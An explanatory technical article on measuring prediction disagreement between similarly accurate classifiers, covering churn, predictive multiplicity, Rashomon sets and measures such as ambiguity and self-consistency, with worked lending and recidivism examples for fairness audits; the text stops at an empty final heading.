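# Measuring prediction disagreement between models, and its use in fairness and safety audits

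## What prediction disagreement is, and why accuracy does not reveal it

Prediction disagreement occurs when two models built for the same task give different answers about the same case. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which the two answers differ. Disagreement matters most where predictions inform decisions about people, as in lending, parole or university admissions. Developers usually choose among such models by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. But accuracy is an average, so two models can be equally accurate while being wrong about different people.

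Take a bank with two models, A and B, and 1,000 loan applications for which it knows the right answer. Each model gets 100 applications wrong, so each is 90% accurate. Sixty of those errors fall on the same applicants. That leaves 40 people whom only A gets wrong and 40 whom only B gets wrong:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
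| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each model can only approve or refuse, so when both are wrong about someone, they have given the same answer. The 60 shared errors therefore produce no disagreement. The 80 people whom only one model gets wrong would receive a loan under one model and a refusal under the other, so the disagreement rate is 8%. If the bank replaced A with B, it would correct 40 decisions and get 40 others wrong, and its accuracy would still be 90%.

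### From score to decision

Models like these are classifiers, which sort cases into classes. Most compute a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and give a positive decision if the score is at or above a decision threshold. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built such models from the records of Catalan prisons. Each model adds up weighted points for facts such as the prisoner's level of education and age at the onset of criminal activity, and predicts that the person will reoffend if the total is at or above the threshold.

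A tiny difference in scores can lead to opposite decisions if the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An applicant who scores 0.51 under model A and 0.49 under model B gets the loan only under A. This is a flip, a case where the two models' decisions differ. An applicant who scores 0.95 under A and 0.70 under B gets the loan under both, although those scores are much further apart. Singh and Castillo's models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

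Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of past cases. Companies retrain a model when they have new data, new input variables or a better algorithm, and any of these changes will alter some scores. Scores also change when the data, variables and algorithm stay the same, because training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a different seed produces a different model from the same data.

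Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues measured this effect in an image classifier in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). They trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of 91.7%, but two runs disagreed, on average, on about 8% of the test images. Giving every run the same starting weights cut disagreement to under 6%, while fixing only the order of the training examples made almost no difference. With both fixed, disagreement vanished on ordinary processors. It was still 3.7% on graphics processors, the usual chips for training neural networks, because they do not carry out the calculations identically each time. Recording the random seed therefore does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce a model's individual decisions.

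### How far accuracy limits disagreement

Two accuracy figures do say something about disagreement, and it is easy to work out how much. Let *a* and *b* be the error rates of the two models, and *s* the share of cases that both get wrong. Only model A is wrong on *a* − *s* of the cases, and only model B on *b* − *s*. With two possible answers, these are exactly the cases on which the models differ, so the disagreement rate *D* is

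*D* = *a* + *b* − 2*s*

In the loan example this gives 10% + 10% − 12% = 8%. Accuracy settles *a* and *b* and leaves *s* open. The overlap *s* can be no larger than the smaller of the two error rates. At that point every mistake of the better model is also a mistake of the worse one, and *D* falls to the difference between the error rates. If the models share no errors at all, *s* is zero and *D* rises to the sum. Hence

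|*a* − *b*| ≤ *D* ≤ *a* + *b*

(Two very poor models, whose error rates add up to more than 100%, must share some errors and cannot reach the upper limit.)

The bank's two models could disagree on anywhere from zero to 20% of cases. *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, written largely at Google, gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. At best, the second model keeps every correct answer of the first and corrects a further 1% of cases, so the two disagree on 1%. At worst, the models are never wrong on the same case, so they disagree on the 10% that the first gets wrong and the 9% that the second gets wrong, a total of 19%.

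Confirming that the second model is better takes far more labels at 19% disagreement than at 1%. A team can collect cases on which the two models differ and have people label the right answers. At 1% disagreement, the new model is right in every such case, and ten labels are enough. At 19%, it is right in only 10 of every 19, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that almost 1,000 labels are needed.

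The upper limit holds for any number of classes because when two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove this and credit a similar theorem to Madani and colleagues in 2004. In the Bhojanapalli study, the image classifiers were each wrong on about 8.3% of images, so two of them could have disagreed on nearly 17%. The observed disagreement was 8%, about half the maximum.

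Models can also reach the maximum disagreement their error rates allow when no model of their type is more accurate. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) constructed a set of 100 data points on which no linear classifier is more than 75% accurate. Four linear classifiers reach 75%, and each misclassifies a different 25 points. Any two of them therefore disagree on 50 points, and there is no point on which all four agree. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the four are tied.

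Models tend to disagree less on real data than they could in principle. Marx and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data, records of US defendants that journalists at ProPublica published in 2016. Their best linear model was wrong about a third of the time, so a model only 1% less accurate could in principle have contradicted it on about two thirds of people. They found one that contradicted it on just over 17%. Singh and Castillo found even less disagreement. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every model. The models weighted the facts about a prisoner differently but still usually agreed, because their errors fell largely on the same people, which no one could have inferred from their accuracy alone.

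Counting disagreement requires only both models' outputs on the same cases. As Cormier and colleagues point out, it does not require knowing the right answers. A bank can therefore compute it for applicants it turned away, whose repayment it will never observe.

### What it means for the applicant, and why a fairness figure misses it

The bank has no reason to prefer either model in the loan example, but its choice decides whether 80 applicants get the money. The bank can defend using a model that is right 90% of the time. It will find it harder to defend refusing a particular applicant when an equally accurate and available model would have approved the loan. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, put this problem of justification at the centre of the subject, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) credits them with the phrase "crisis of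 justifiability". They also saw an opportunity, because a developer with several equally accurate models can choose among them on other grounds without losing accuracy. Marx and colleagues drew the more demanding conclusion that people whose prediction depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

The harm a flip does depends on how the prediction is then used. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment during the 2022 admissions cycle of a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. The two models performed similarly and gave almost identical average scores, but they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the score scale. Such differences are much more likely with ten possible values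 than with two. Admissions officers saw one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, an applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result is evidence against assuming that every disagreement between models leads to an arbitrary decision. But the experts read whole applications and were free to disregard the score, whereas a lender that applies a threshold automatically has no such check. The margin of error is also consistent with an effect of about one percentage point, which is not negligible in a pool where 5.4% of applicants were admitted.

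A common fairness audit compares error rates or approval rates between groups, using only the decisions of the model in service. It cannot measure disagreement, which requires comparing the decisions of different models. Suppose the bank's 1,000 applicants fall into two groups of 500, with the same share of good borrowers in each. Each model makes 50 errors in each group, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful approvals, so an audit of either model would find the same error rates and approval rates in both groups. Now suppose the two models share 45 of their 50 errors in the first group, but only 15 of 50 in the second. The totals match the original example, with 60 shared errors and 80 flips. Ten of the flips fall in the first group and 70 in the second, so the disagreement rates are 2% and 14%.

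Such gaps also appear in real data. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports, from tests on a collection of face photographs, that similar models can disagree more about people in some racial groups than in others, even when the models perform equally well for each group. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, showed that methods which optimise only for accuracy and group fairness can increase disagreement even when they score well on both.

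The Catalan results seem to conflict with this finding. Singh and Castillo suggest that requiring small error gaps between groups, along with other constraints, may have helped keep disagreement low because fewer models qualify. The two findings come from different data and kinds of model, and a fairness requirement probably raises disagreement in some cases and lowers it in others.

### Where the idea came from

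Statisticians have long known that many models can fit the same data equally well. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave this fact its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Removing 2–3% of the training data at random could produce a quite different decision tree that was almost exactly as accurate.

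Breiman was concerned with explanation. If equally good models differ on which variables matter, a scientist has no good reason to believe whichever one was fitted first. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, similarly argues that a modeller cannot determine from the data which model generated them. Later researchers formalised the idea as the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy lies within a stated tolerance of a reference model's. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a reference model that is 90% accurate, every model of that kind with at least 89% accuracy belongs to the set.

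Engineers encountered prediction disagreement through a different problem. Cormier and colleagues studied products whose developers keep launching improved versions, a situation they called "The Curse of Version 2.0". Each launch improves some answers and changes many others without improving them. These unnecessary changes confuse users, disrupt other software that relies on the outputs, and make it hard to tell whether the new version is better. They named the disagreement rate between such versions churn.

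In 2020, Marx and colleagues applied the Rashomon effect to decisions rather than explanations. They defined predictive multiplicity as the existence of similarly accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same individual, and they measured it in recidivism data. Their definition is narrower than Breiman's because two models can use different variables and still make the same prediction for everyone, as the Catalan prison models nearly do.

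Research on churn counts flips when one model actually replaces another, while research on multiplicity counts them across all the models a developer could defensibly have chosen. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn*, a 2023 workshop paper, observed that researchers had mostly studied the two separately and had sometimes confused them. Its experiments indicated that they are distinct.

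*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows how churn and multiplicity are connected, partly through the upper limit derived above. If the reference model has error rate *a* and the tolerance is *t*, any model in the Rashomon set has an error rate of at most *a* + *t*, so it can contradict the reference model on at most a fraction 2*a* + *t* of cases. Marx and colleagues had already proved this bound for multiplicity.

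Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data and marked the test cases on which similarly accurate networks disagreed. They then simulated an update and checked which predictions flipped. When the update added the last 5% of the training data, they had already marked between 73% and 91% of the cases that flipped. When it doubled the data, the share was between 44% and 68%. A lender that looked for disagreement before launch could therefore foresee most of the flips from a small update, but would miss between 32% and 56% of those from a large one.

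## Deciding which models to compare

A disagreement rate measures different things depending on which models are compared. Suppose the bank trains its loan model twice, changing only the seed, and the two versions disagree on 3% of applicants. A third version, trained on a different year's loans, disagrees with each of them on 10%. The 3% reflects randomness in training, while the 10% mostly reflects which past borrowers the model was trained on, so an auditor can't use one figure in place of the other.

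### What to vary

| What differs between the models | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Seed | Does chance in training decide a person's outcome? |
| Training sample | Would the outcome change if the developer had happened to collect other past cases? |
| Features (input variables) | Does the outcome depend on which facts the developer chose to use? |
| Hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree) | Does the outcome depend on technical settings? |
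| Model type | Does the outcome depend on the choice of algorithm? |
| Later data | Whose decisions will an update change? |

To isolate one cause, the auditor has to keep everything else the same. But when Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed both the starting weights and the order of the examples, disagreement fell by far more than the sum of the reductions from fixing each alone. Varying one thing at a time can therefore show that a cause matters, but not what share of the disagreement it accounts for. On graphics processors, it also helps to train twice with the same seed and settings, because any disagreement between those two runs comes from the hardware.

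An old and a new version of a model usually differ in several respects. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* points out that every update involves new choices, so decisions can change even when the population has not. An auditor can use a seed pair as a baseline. If the bank's update flips 6% of decisions and a new seed alone flips 5%, the bank can hardly attribute most of the flips to what the model learned from newer loans.

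Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, distinguish choices that developers make deliberately for a known effect, choices they make by convention, and arbitrary ones such as the seed. A bank that drops a variable because the law forbids its use can give that reason to an applicant whose decision flips, but it has no such reason to give when the flip comes from a change of seed. Ganesh and colleagues add that every real choice mixes the three, so an auditor should ask the developer to justify each setting and vary those the developer cannot justify well.

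The training sample deserves particular attention because its labels could have turned out differently. A borrower who repaid might have lost a job and defaulted, and the bank would then have trained on a different label. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study the disagreement that follows from this randomness. They compare models produced by the same selection process, whatever their accuracy, whereas research on Rashomon sets compares models of similar accuracy, however they were produced. A rejected applicant could ask whether they would have got the same answer if the bank had run its procedure again, or whether any comparably accurate model would have approved them, and the answer to both can be yes.

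### How much worse a comparison model may be

The Rashomon set's tolerance determines which models belong to it. Marx and colleagues argue against a tolerance of zero, because a model that does slightly worse on past data may do better in deployment. They recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably contains the model that would perform best in deployment. A developer can judge how wide that is from a confidence interval for accuracy on new cases, obtained for instance by bootstrapping (drawing new samples with replacement from the existing data).

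If the bank measures 90% accuracy on 1,000 test applicants, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so a tolerance near two points is defensible. With 100,000 applicants, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. A tolerance of ten points would suit a test set of about 35 people.

The tolerance can change the result a great deal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) compares tolerances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 for models that predict when equipment will fail. On one of its four datasets, only one model met the strictest tolerance, so there was no other model to compare it with. Measured disagreement rose markedly as the tolerance grew. Disagreement can still be high at a strict tolerance. On another of the datasets, some measures reached their maximum even at 0.01.

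Looser tolerances also admit disproportionately many worse models, because there are far more ways to make ten extra mistakes among 1,000 applicants than to make one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows formally that the size of the Rashomon set grows exponentially with the number of cases, and faster at looser tolerances. In a large dataset, a typical model in the set is expected to be as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. Ordinary training aims for accuracy and may not produce such models, but a search of the whole set will find them.

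Singh and Castillo derive a limit on how much models can disagree, which an auditor can compute before training any model. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. If 100 models have an average error rate of 11%, the most a one-point tolerance allows the bank, an even spread means that 11 models are wrong about each person, so 11 × 89 = 979 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree about that person. The models must therefore agree with one another at least 80% of the time on average. A ten-point tolerance allows an average error rate of 20%, which lowers the guarantee to 68%. In the Catalan prison data, the guarantee weakened as Singh and Castillo raised the tolerance from 1% to 5%, but the observed agreement stayed high, so a looser tolerance permits more disagreement but does not necessarily produce it.

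Since no single tolerance is obviously right, Marx and colleagues compute their measures for every possible value and plot the results to show whether a small change in the tolerance would greatly change the reported figure. They also advise using the most accurate available model as the reference, because a less accurate one allows for more disagreement with other models.

Models can also be selected for comparison by performance measures other than accuracy. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, selected models by training loss, by how well they rank positive cases above negative ones, and by how closely their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They found that results vary considerably with the measure, and they advise using the one the developer cares about. For example, if a bank chooses its model for how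 well it ranks applicants, the alternatives should be the models that rank them nearly as well.

### Finding the models

For most kinds of model, nobody can list the whole Rashomon set. Two exceptions show how much a partial search can miss.

Marx and colleagues solved the problem for linear classifiers without listing them. For each person in the data, they searched for the most accurate linear model that contradicts the reference model's prediction about that person. If its accuracy falls within the tolerance, the person's prediction depends on the choice of model. On the COMPAS records, with a tolerance of 1%, this was true of 44% of people, a share called the ambiguity. They then trained 1,100 linear models with different settings on the same data, as a developer without special tools might. With these models, the measured ambiguity was only 10%, and the largest disagreement between the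 reference and any single alternative fell from 17% to 7%. They conclude that such ad hoc training can detect conflicting predictions but cannot show that there are none.

The other exception is the sparse decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin et al., 2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm guaranteed to find every such tree within the tolerance. The sampling methods tested for comparison kept finding the same trees, and most of the trees they found fell outside the tolerance.

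### Why the training data should vary too

Despite these results, ad hoc training can work well for audits of other models if the developer varies the training data as well as the settings, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) show in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They ran three main experiments with decision trees, as part of a proposal for meeting the European Union's rules on high-risk AI.

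Their synthetic test has a known right answer. They generated points in four clouds on a plane, two for each label. Two of the clouds stand apart, so their points are easy to classify. The other two, with opposite labels, lie exactly on top of each other. Half of all cases are therefore undecidable, and equally good models ought to split evenly on them. The researchers varied tree depth, splitting rule and seed in the same way throughout, and changed only how they supplied the training data:

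- 10,000 trees, all trained on the same 8,000 points
- 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn with replacement from those 8,000
- 10,000 trees trained on bootstrapped samples of that kind
- 10,000 trees, each trained on 8,000 entirely new points

Trees trained on the same points made similar predictions even where the labels were random, so comparing them missed much of the disagreement. This is probably because deep trees memorise their training labels, and these trees all had the same ones. Training each tree on fresh data gave the right answer. Bootstrapping came close, even with 200 trees, and fell short only in finding the cases where predictions were most evenly split. It is also more practical, because it only requires resampling an existing dataset, and few developers can collect thousands of new ones.

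The synthetic test also shows how a tolerance can be stricter than it looks. Half the cases are coin tosses, so no rule can be expected to beat 75% accuracy. The best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test points, and the extra 3.2 points are what one would expect from picking the luckiest of thousands of trees on a single test set. A tolerance of ten points below the best tree was therefore only about seven points below the best achievable accuracy. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the reference model on one set of cases and measuring its accuracy on another.

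The second experiment used census survey records from California to predict whether a person has a job. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees under each of six conditions. The baseline used the same sample of 7,000 people for every tree. Two conditions bootstrapped that sample, one drawing 2,800 records for each tree and the other 4,200. Another left out one of the 13 features at random, another added slight noise to the data, and the last trained each tree on a new sample of 7,000 people.

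Reusing the same data found the fewest contested people, and leaving out a feature did little better. Bootstrapping, noise and new data gave similar results. Both kinds of bootstrapping even found more people than new data did for whom at least 40% of models gave the minority prediction. But each bootstrapped tree was trained on fewer than half as many distinct people as a tree with a full new sample, and trees trained on less data vary more, so some of the extra disagreement may come from the smaller samples rather than from real doubt about the person.

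The tolerance in this experiment was again ten percentage points, which admits clearly worse models. The best tree was 77.6% accurate, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy still qualified. Always guessing the more common answer would score about 53%, so a tree could lose two fifths of the best tree's advantage over guessing and still count as comparable. If a complaint relied on a tree that weak, a bank could fairly reply that it had good reason not to use that tree. By the confidence-interval reasoning above, a test set of 7,000 people justifies a tolerance of about one point.

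The main finding does not seem to depend on this loose tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, varying the data also revealed more conflict in neural networks and in XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees. Bootstrapping also beat fixed data in nearly all of a larger set of tests, which covered five model types and datasets on credit, education, recidivism and medicine. In those tests, however, the researchers set each tolerance so that at least 200 of 2,000 trained models would qualify. This works for comparing search methods, but it would be a poor rule for an audit because it counts that many models as comparable however poorly they perform.

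The third experiment compared ad hoc training with the complete list of trees that TreeFARMS produces. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data with a tolerance of 0.05, TreeFARMS found over two million qualifying trees and an ambiguity of 0.520. A set of 500 trees trained on bootstrapped data reached 0.480, so it missed only about one in 13 of the people whose prediction depends on the choice of tree. Ad hoc training overestimated the number of more evenly split cases on COMPAS and on a dataset of student dropouts, and tended to underestimate it on a European social survey. Frohnapfel and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to weighting, since the full list counts every tree equally while ad hoc training favours trees that a developer is likely to end up with.

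Five hundred trees captured 92% of the ambiguity in this test, while Marx's 1,100 linear models captured less than a quarter. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different model types and tolerances, but it fits the view that the variety of models matters more than their number. Marx and colleagues varied only the settings. Short trees on twelve yes-or-no variables are also an easy case, and a search of neural networks can't be checked against a complete list. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore caution that even when all the trained models agree about someone, an undiscovered model may disagree.

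### Do updates flip the same people?

Finding the contested cases before launch also helps to predict whom an update will affect, as the simulated updates by Watson-Daniels and colleagues showed. Broken down by dataset, the results for their standard network were:

| Data | Flagged by changing the seed | Flipped by adding the last 5% of data | Share of those flips flagged | Flipped by doubling the data | Share of those flips flagged |
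|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit default | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

Flagging 5% of cases at random would catch about 5% of the flips, so the overlap is far too large to be chance. The last mortgage figure deserves little weight because it implies an overlap of 2.9% of all cases (68% of 4.2%), but changing the seed flagged only 2.1%.

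Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that predictions are slightly more sensitive to the choice of model than to new data. The table supports this for small updates. But doubling the data flipped predictions in more census and mortgage cases than changing the seed did. This happened even though the seed comparison had more chances to find disagreement, since it counted a case if any two of several networks disagreed, while the update comparison used only one pair.

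The simulated updates drew old and new records from the same pool. A real update after a recession would add borrowers who behave differently, and could flip many more unflagged decisions. The flagged set also came only from models trained with different random seeds. Adding bootstrapped models might catch more of the flips but also flag more people whose decisions never change.

The type of model also matters. In the same test, a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty had more contested cases than the standard network, between 10% and 14%. Its scores were also a poor guide to which cases were unstable under the standard network. An audit should therefore use the type of model that is in service.

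### Choosing a comparison in practice

For an auditor who can retrain the model, the choice depends on the complaint or risk at issue:

- If the worry is that chance decides individual cases, train several copies that differ only in their seeds.
- If the question is whether a comparably accurate model would have decided differently, vary the seed, the settings and a bootstrapped training sample together. Base the tolerance on the margin of error in accuracy, and show the result for stricter and looser values.
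- If the model is a linear classifier or a sparse decision tree, use an exact method where the data are small enough.
- If an update is due, run the old and new versions on the same cases and use a seed pair as the baseline.

Outside auditors often have no training data and cannot retrain models. In that case, the most useful step is to ask for existing models. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that companies store a few accurate alternatives, and an auditor could request those or just their outputs on a chosen set of cases. To study an update, an auditor could request earlier versions of the product. An auditor without access to an old version can still submit the same test cases before and after the update and count how many predictions changed.

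If the company discloses only an error rate, the auditor can still apply the upper limit of twice the error rate plus the tolerance. With a 2% error rate and a one-point tolerance, no model in the Rashomon set can disagree with the company's model on more than 5% of cases. Recidivism models have much higher error rates, so the limit rules out almost nothing for them.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines the average confidence of several models with a test of how much each model's output changes when the input changes slightly. An auditor with access to a single model could run that test alone, though the paper's version alters the model's internal representation of a case, which a company may not expose. An auditor who can only submit applications could change an income figure by a few euros and see whether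 the decision flips. That would identify fragile decisions, but a decision can stay the same under every such change and still differ in a retrained model.

Banerjee and colleagues also note that online marketplaces now offer thousands of ready-made models. An auditor can run several of them on the same cases, provided they perform the same task about equally well. A buyer could use the results to see how much depends on the choice of product. They wouldn't help a rejected applicant find out whether the bank's own procedure would have given the same answer if it were run again.

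## Choosing a measure of disagreement

Running several models on the same people produces a table of decisions, with a row for each person and a column for each model. Every measure of disagreement summarizes that table, and different summaries can give very different impressions. Suppose the bank has a reference model and 100 alternatives. Each alternative differs from the reference on five of 1,000 applicants, and no applicant is in more than one of these groups of five. Switching from the reference to any alternative would change 0.5% of decisions, and any two alternatives disagree on 1% of applicants. Yet half of all applicants could have received a different decision from some model. All three figures are correct, so an auditor needs to decide which one is relevant to the complaint before computing anything.

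### Comparing pairs of models

The disagreement rate compares two columns of the table. For models *f* and *g* and *n* cases,

*D*(*f*, *g*) = (number of cases on which *f* and *g* differ) / *n*

This is the natural measure for comparing just two models, such as the bank's current model and its replacement. Churn has the same formula.

With *M* models there are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, and the average pairwise disagreement is the mean of *D* over all of them. It estimates how often two randomly chosen models would give different predictions for a randomly chosen person. Singh and Castillo found that their prison models agreed 91% of the time, which is an average pairwise disagreement of 9%.

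An average doesn't show how disagreement is spread across applicants. An average pairwise disagreement of 5% could mean that about 2.6% of the models differ from the rest on every applicant, which few people would worry about, or that the models split evenly on one applicant in ten and agree on everyone else. To tell which, the auditor has to look at the predictions for individual applicants.

### Measuring disagreement about one person

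Say that 70 of 100 models approve an applicant and 30 refuse. The conflict ratio is the minority's share of the votes. If *k* models are in the minority,

conflict ratio = *k* / *M* = 30/100 = 0.30

Pairwise disagreement for this applicant is the share of model pairs that differ. Each of the 30 refusing models differs from each of the 70 approving ones, which makes 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs:

pairwise disagreement = 2*k*(*M* − *k*) / (*M*(*M* − 1)) = 2 · 30 · 70 / (100 · 99) = 0.424

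Self-consistency is the probability that two models agree, so it is 1 − 0.424 = 0.576. If the auditor averages pairwise disagreement over all applicants, the result equals the earlier average, because both calculations count the same combinations of model pairs and applicants.

| Votes among 100 models | Conflict ratio | Pairwise disagreement | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
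| 99 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.30 | 0.424 | 0.576 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

For a fixed number of models, all three measures rank people in the same order, and each can be converted into the others. But they are easy to misread. More than two thirds of the models approve the applicant, yet a self-consistency of 0.576 sounds close to a coin toss. A bank that reviews everyone with a self-consistency below 0.75 is reviewing people for whom more than about 15% of models differ from the majority. The conflict ratio is probably the easiest measure to explain to an applicant.

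Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), introduced self-consistency as a property of a training process. They estimated it by training a set of models, usually 101, on bootstrapped samples. For one type of model on the COMPAS records, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means more than 18% of the models disagreed with the majority prediction. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly.

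Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from statistical variance, which weights disagreements by the cost of each kind of mistake. Because those costs have no upper limit, neither does variance, so they removed the costs to get a fixed scale. Costs still affect the result through the decision threshold. If a bad loan costs the bank three times as much as a lost customer, its threshold should be 0.75 rather than 0.5, and the models will then disagree about applicants who score around 0.75. An auditor should therefore measure self-consistency at the threshold the bank actually uses.

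Self-consistency does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. Cooper and colleagues point out that all 101 models can agree about a person and all be wrong.

A vote count also measures agreement only on the exact application submitted. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, give the example of ten models that screen university applicants. All ten accept Alice, and would still accept her if her grade average were 0.01 higher or lower. All ten also accept Mary, but they split five to five on Mike, whose average is 0.01 below hers. Alice and Mary both have perfect self-consistency, although Mary's acceptance is far more fragile.

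Their remedy is to create slightly altered copies of each applicant and run every model on every copy. One score measures how well the models agree with one another across the copies, and a second measures how consistent each model's own predictions are across them. This takes more computation, and the result depends on which alterations count as slight. The method is worth using when inputs contain small errors, such as an applicant's rounded estimate of monthly spending.

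### Counting the people whose decision could change

Ambiguity and discrepancy both start from a reference model, normally the one in service. Marx and colleagues defined them as numbers of people, and later papers usually divide by the size of the dataset. For a reference model *f*₀ and a Rashomon set *R*,

ambiguity = (number of cases on which at least one model in *R* contradicts *f*₀) / *n*

discrepancy = the largest value of *D*(*f*₀, *g*) for any model *g* in *R*

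Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one comparably accurate model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions the bank could change by switching to a single such model. Discrepancy cannot exceed ambiguity, because everyone whose decision changes under a single model also counts towards ambiguity.

Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. For the four tied linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues constructed, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On the COMPAS records, with a tolerance of 1%, discrepancy was just over 17% and ambiguity was 44%, so no single replacement could have changed every contested prediction. A defendant deciding whether to appeal would care about ambiguity, and a court choosing between two products would care about discrepancy.

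Ambiguity counts a case the same whether one model disagrees or half of them do. In the opening example, only one model out of 100 disagrees with the reference on each of the 500 contested applicants, yet all 500 count in full. In a more extreme case, Marx and colleagues ran an exact search on the COMPAS data and found a model that reversed the best model's prediction for one defendant but had the same error rates on both the training data and held-out data. On the held-out data, the two models' predictions were otherwise the same.

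If the defendant cited that model in an appeal, the developer could reply that nobody would have trained it for any other purpose. The reply has some force if the question is whether chance decided the case, since ordinary training would almost never produce the opposite result. It is weaker if the developer has to justify preferring its own model, because the other model is just as accurate.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a compromise, which counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold *q*:

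ambiguity above *q* = (number of cases with a conflict ratio greater than *q*) / *n*

They call it δ-ambiguity. When *q* = 0, it equals ordinary ambiguity, provided the reference model is in the set. When *q* = 0.05, it falls from 50% to zero in the opening example, but the applicant with a 70-to-30 vote still counts as ambiguous.

Choosing *q* means judging how much dissent matters, and a company could choose a high value to make its figure look small. Plotting the result for every *q* from 0 to 0.5 avoids this problem. In the synthetic test where half the cases were coin tosses, the correct curve is a flat line at 50%, because the models should split evenly on those cases and agree on the rest. A curve that starts high and falls quickly would mean many people face a few dissenting models but hardly anyone faces an even split.

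### Why ambiguity grows with the number of models

Adding a model to the set can raise ambiguity and discrepancy or leave them unchanged, but can't lower them. The new model may make more people contested, but anyone already contested remains so, because the model whose prediction differed from the reference is still in the set. Discrepancy can't fall because it is a maximum over the same models.

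How much this matters depends on how many people face a small amount of dissent. Suppose that, for every applicant, a newly trained model has a 1% chance of contradicting the reference. The chance that at least one of *M* models does so is 1 − 0.99^*M*, while the chance that two new models disagree is 2 · 0.01 · 0.99, however many the auditor trains:

| Models trained | Expected ambiguity | Expected average pairwise disagreement |
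|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0% |

Two auditors could examine the same bank and report ambiguities of 10% and 63% only because one trained more models. Real data are usually less extreme, because many people get the same prediction from every reasonable model. In the Californian employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that ambiguity levelled off after a fairly small number of models. An auditor can check whether it has levelled off by plotting ambiguity against the number of models.

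To compare ambiguity between two audits with different numbers of models, the auditor can repeatedly draw subsets of the larger set that are the same size as the smaller set, and average the ambiguity over the draws. Average pairwise disagreement needs no such adjustment because adding models only makes the estimate more precise, although the estimate still depends on how the auditor obtained the models.

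Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, warn that any estimate from part of the Rashomon set is an underestimate. This holds for ambiguity and discrepancy, but an average can err in either direction, and so can ambiguity when it counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a positive threshold. If two of four models dissent on a person, the conflict ratio is 0.5. Adding a fifth model that does not dissent lowers the ratio to 0.4, so the person no longer counts toward ambiguity at a threshold of 0.45.

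### Correcting for chance

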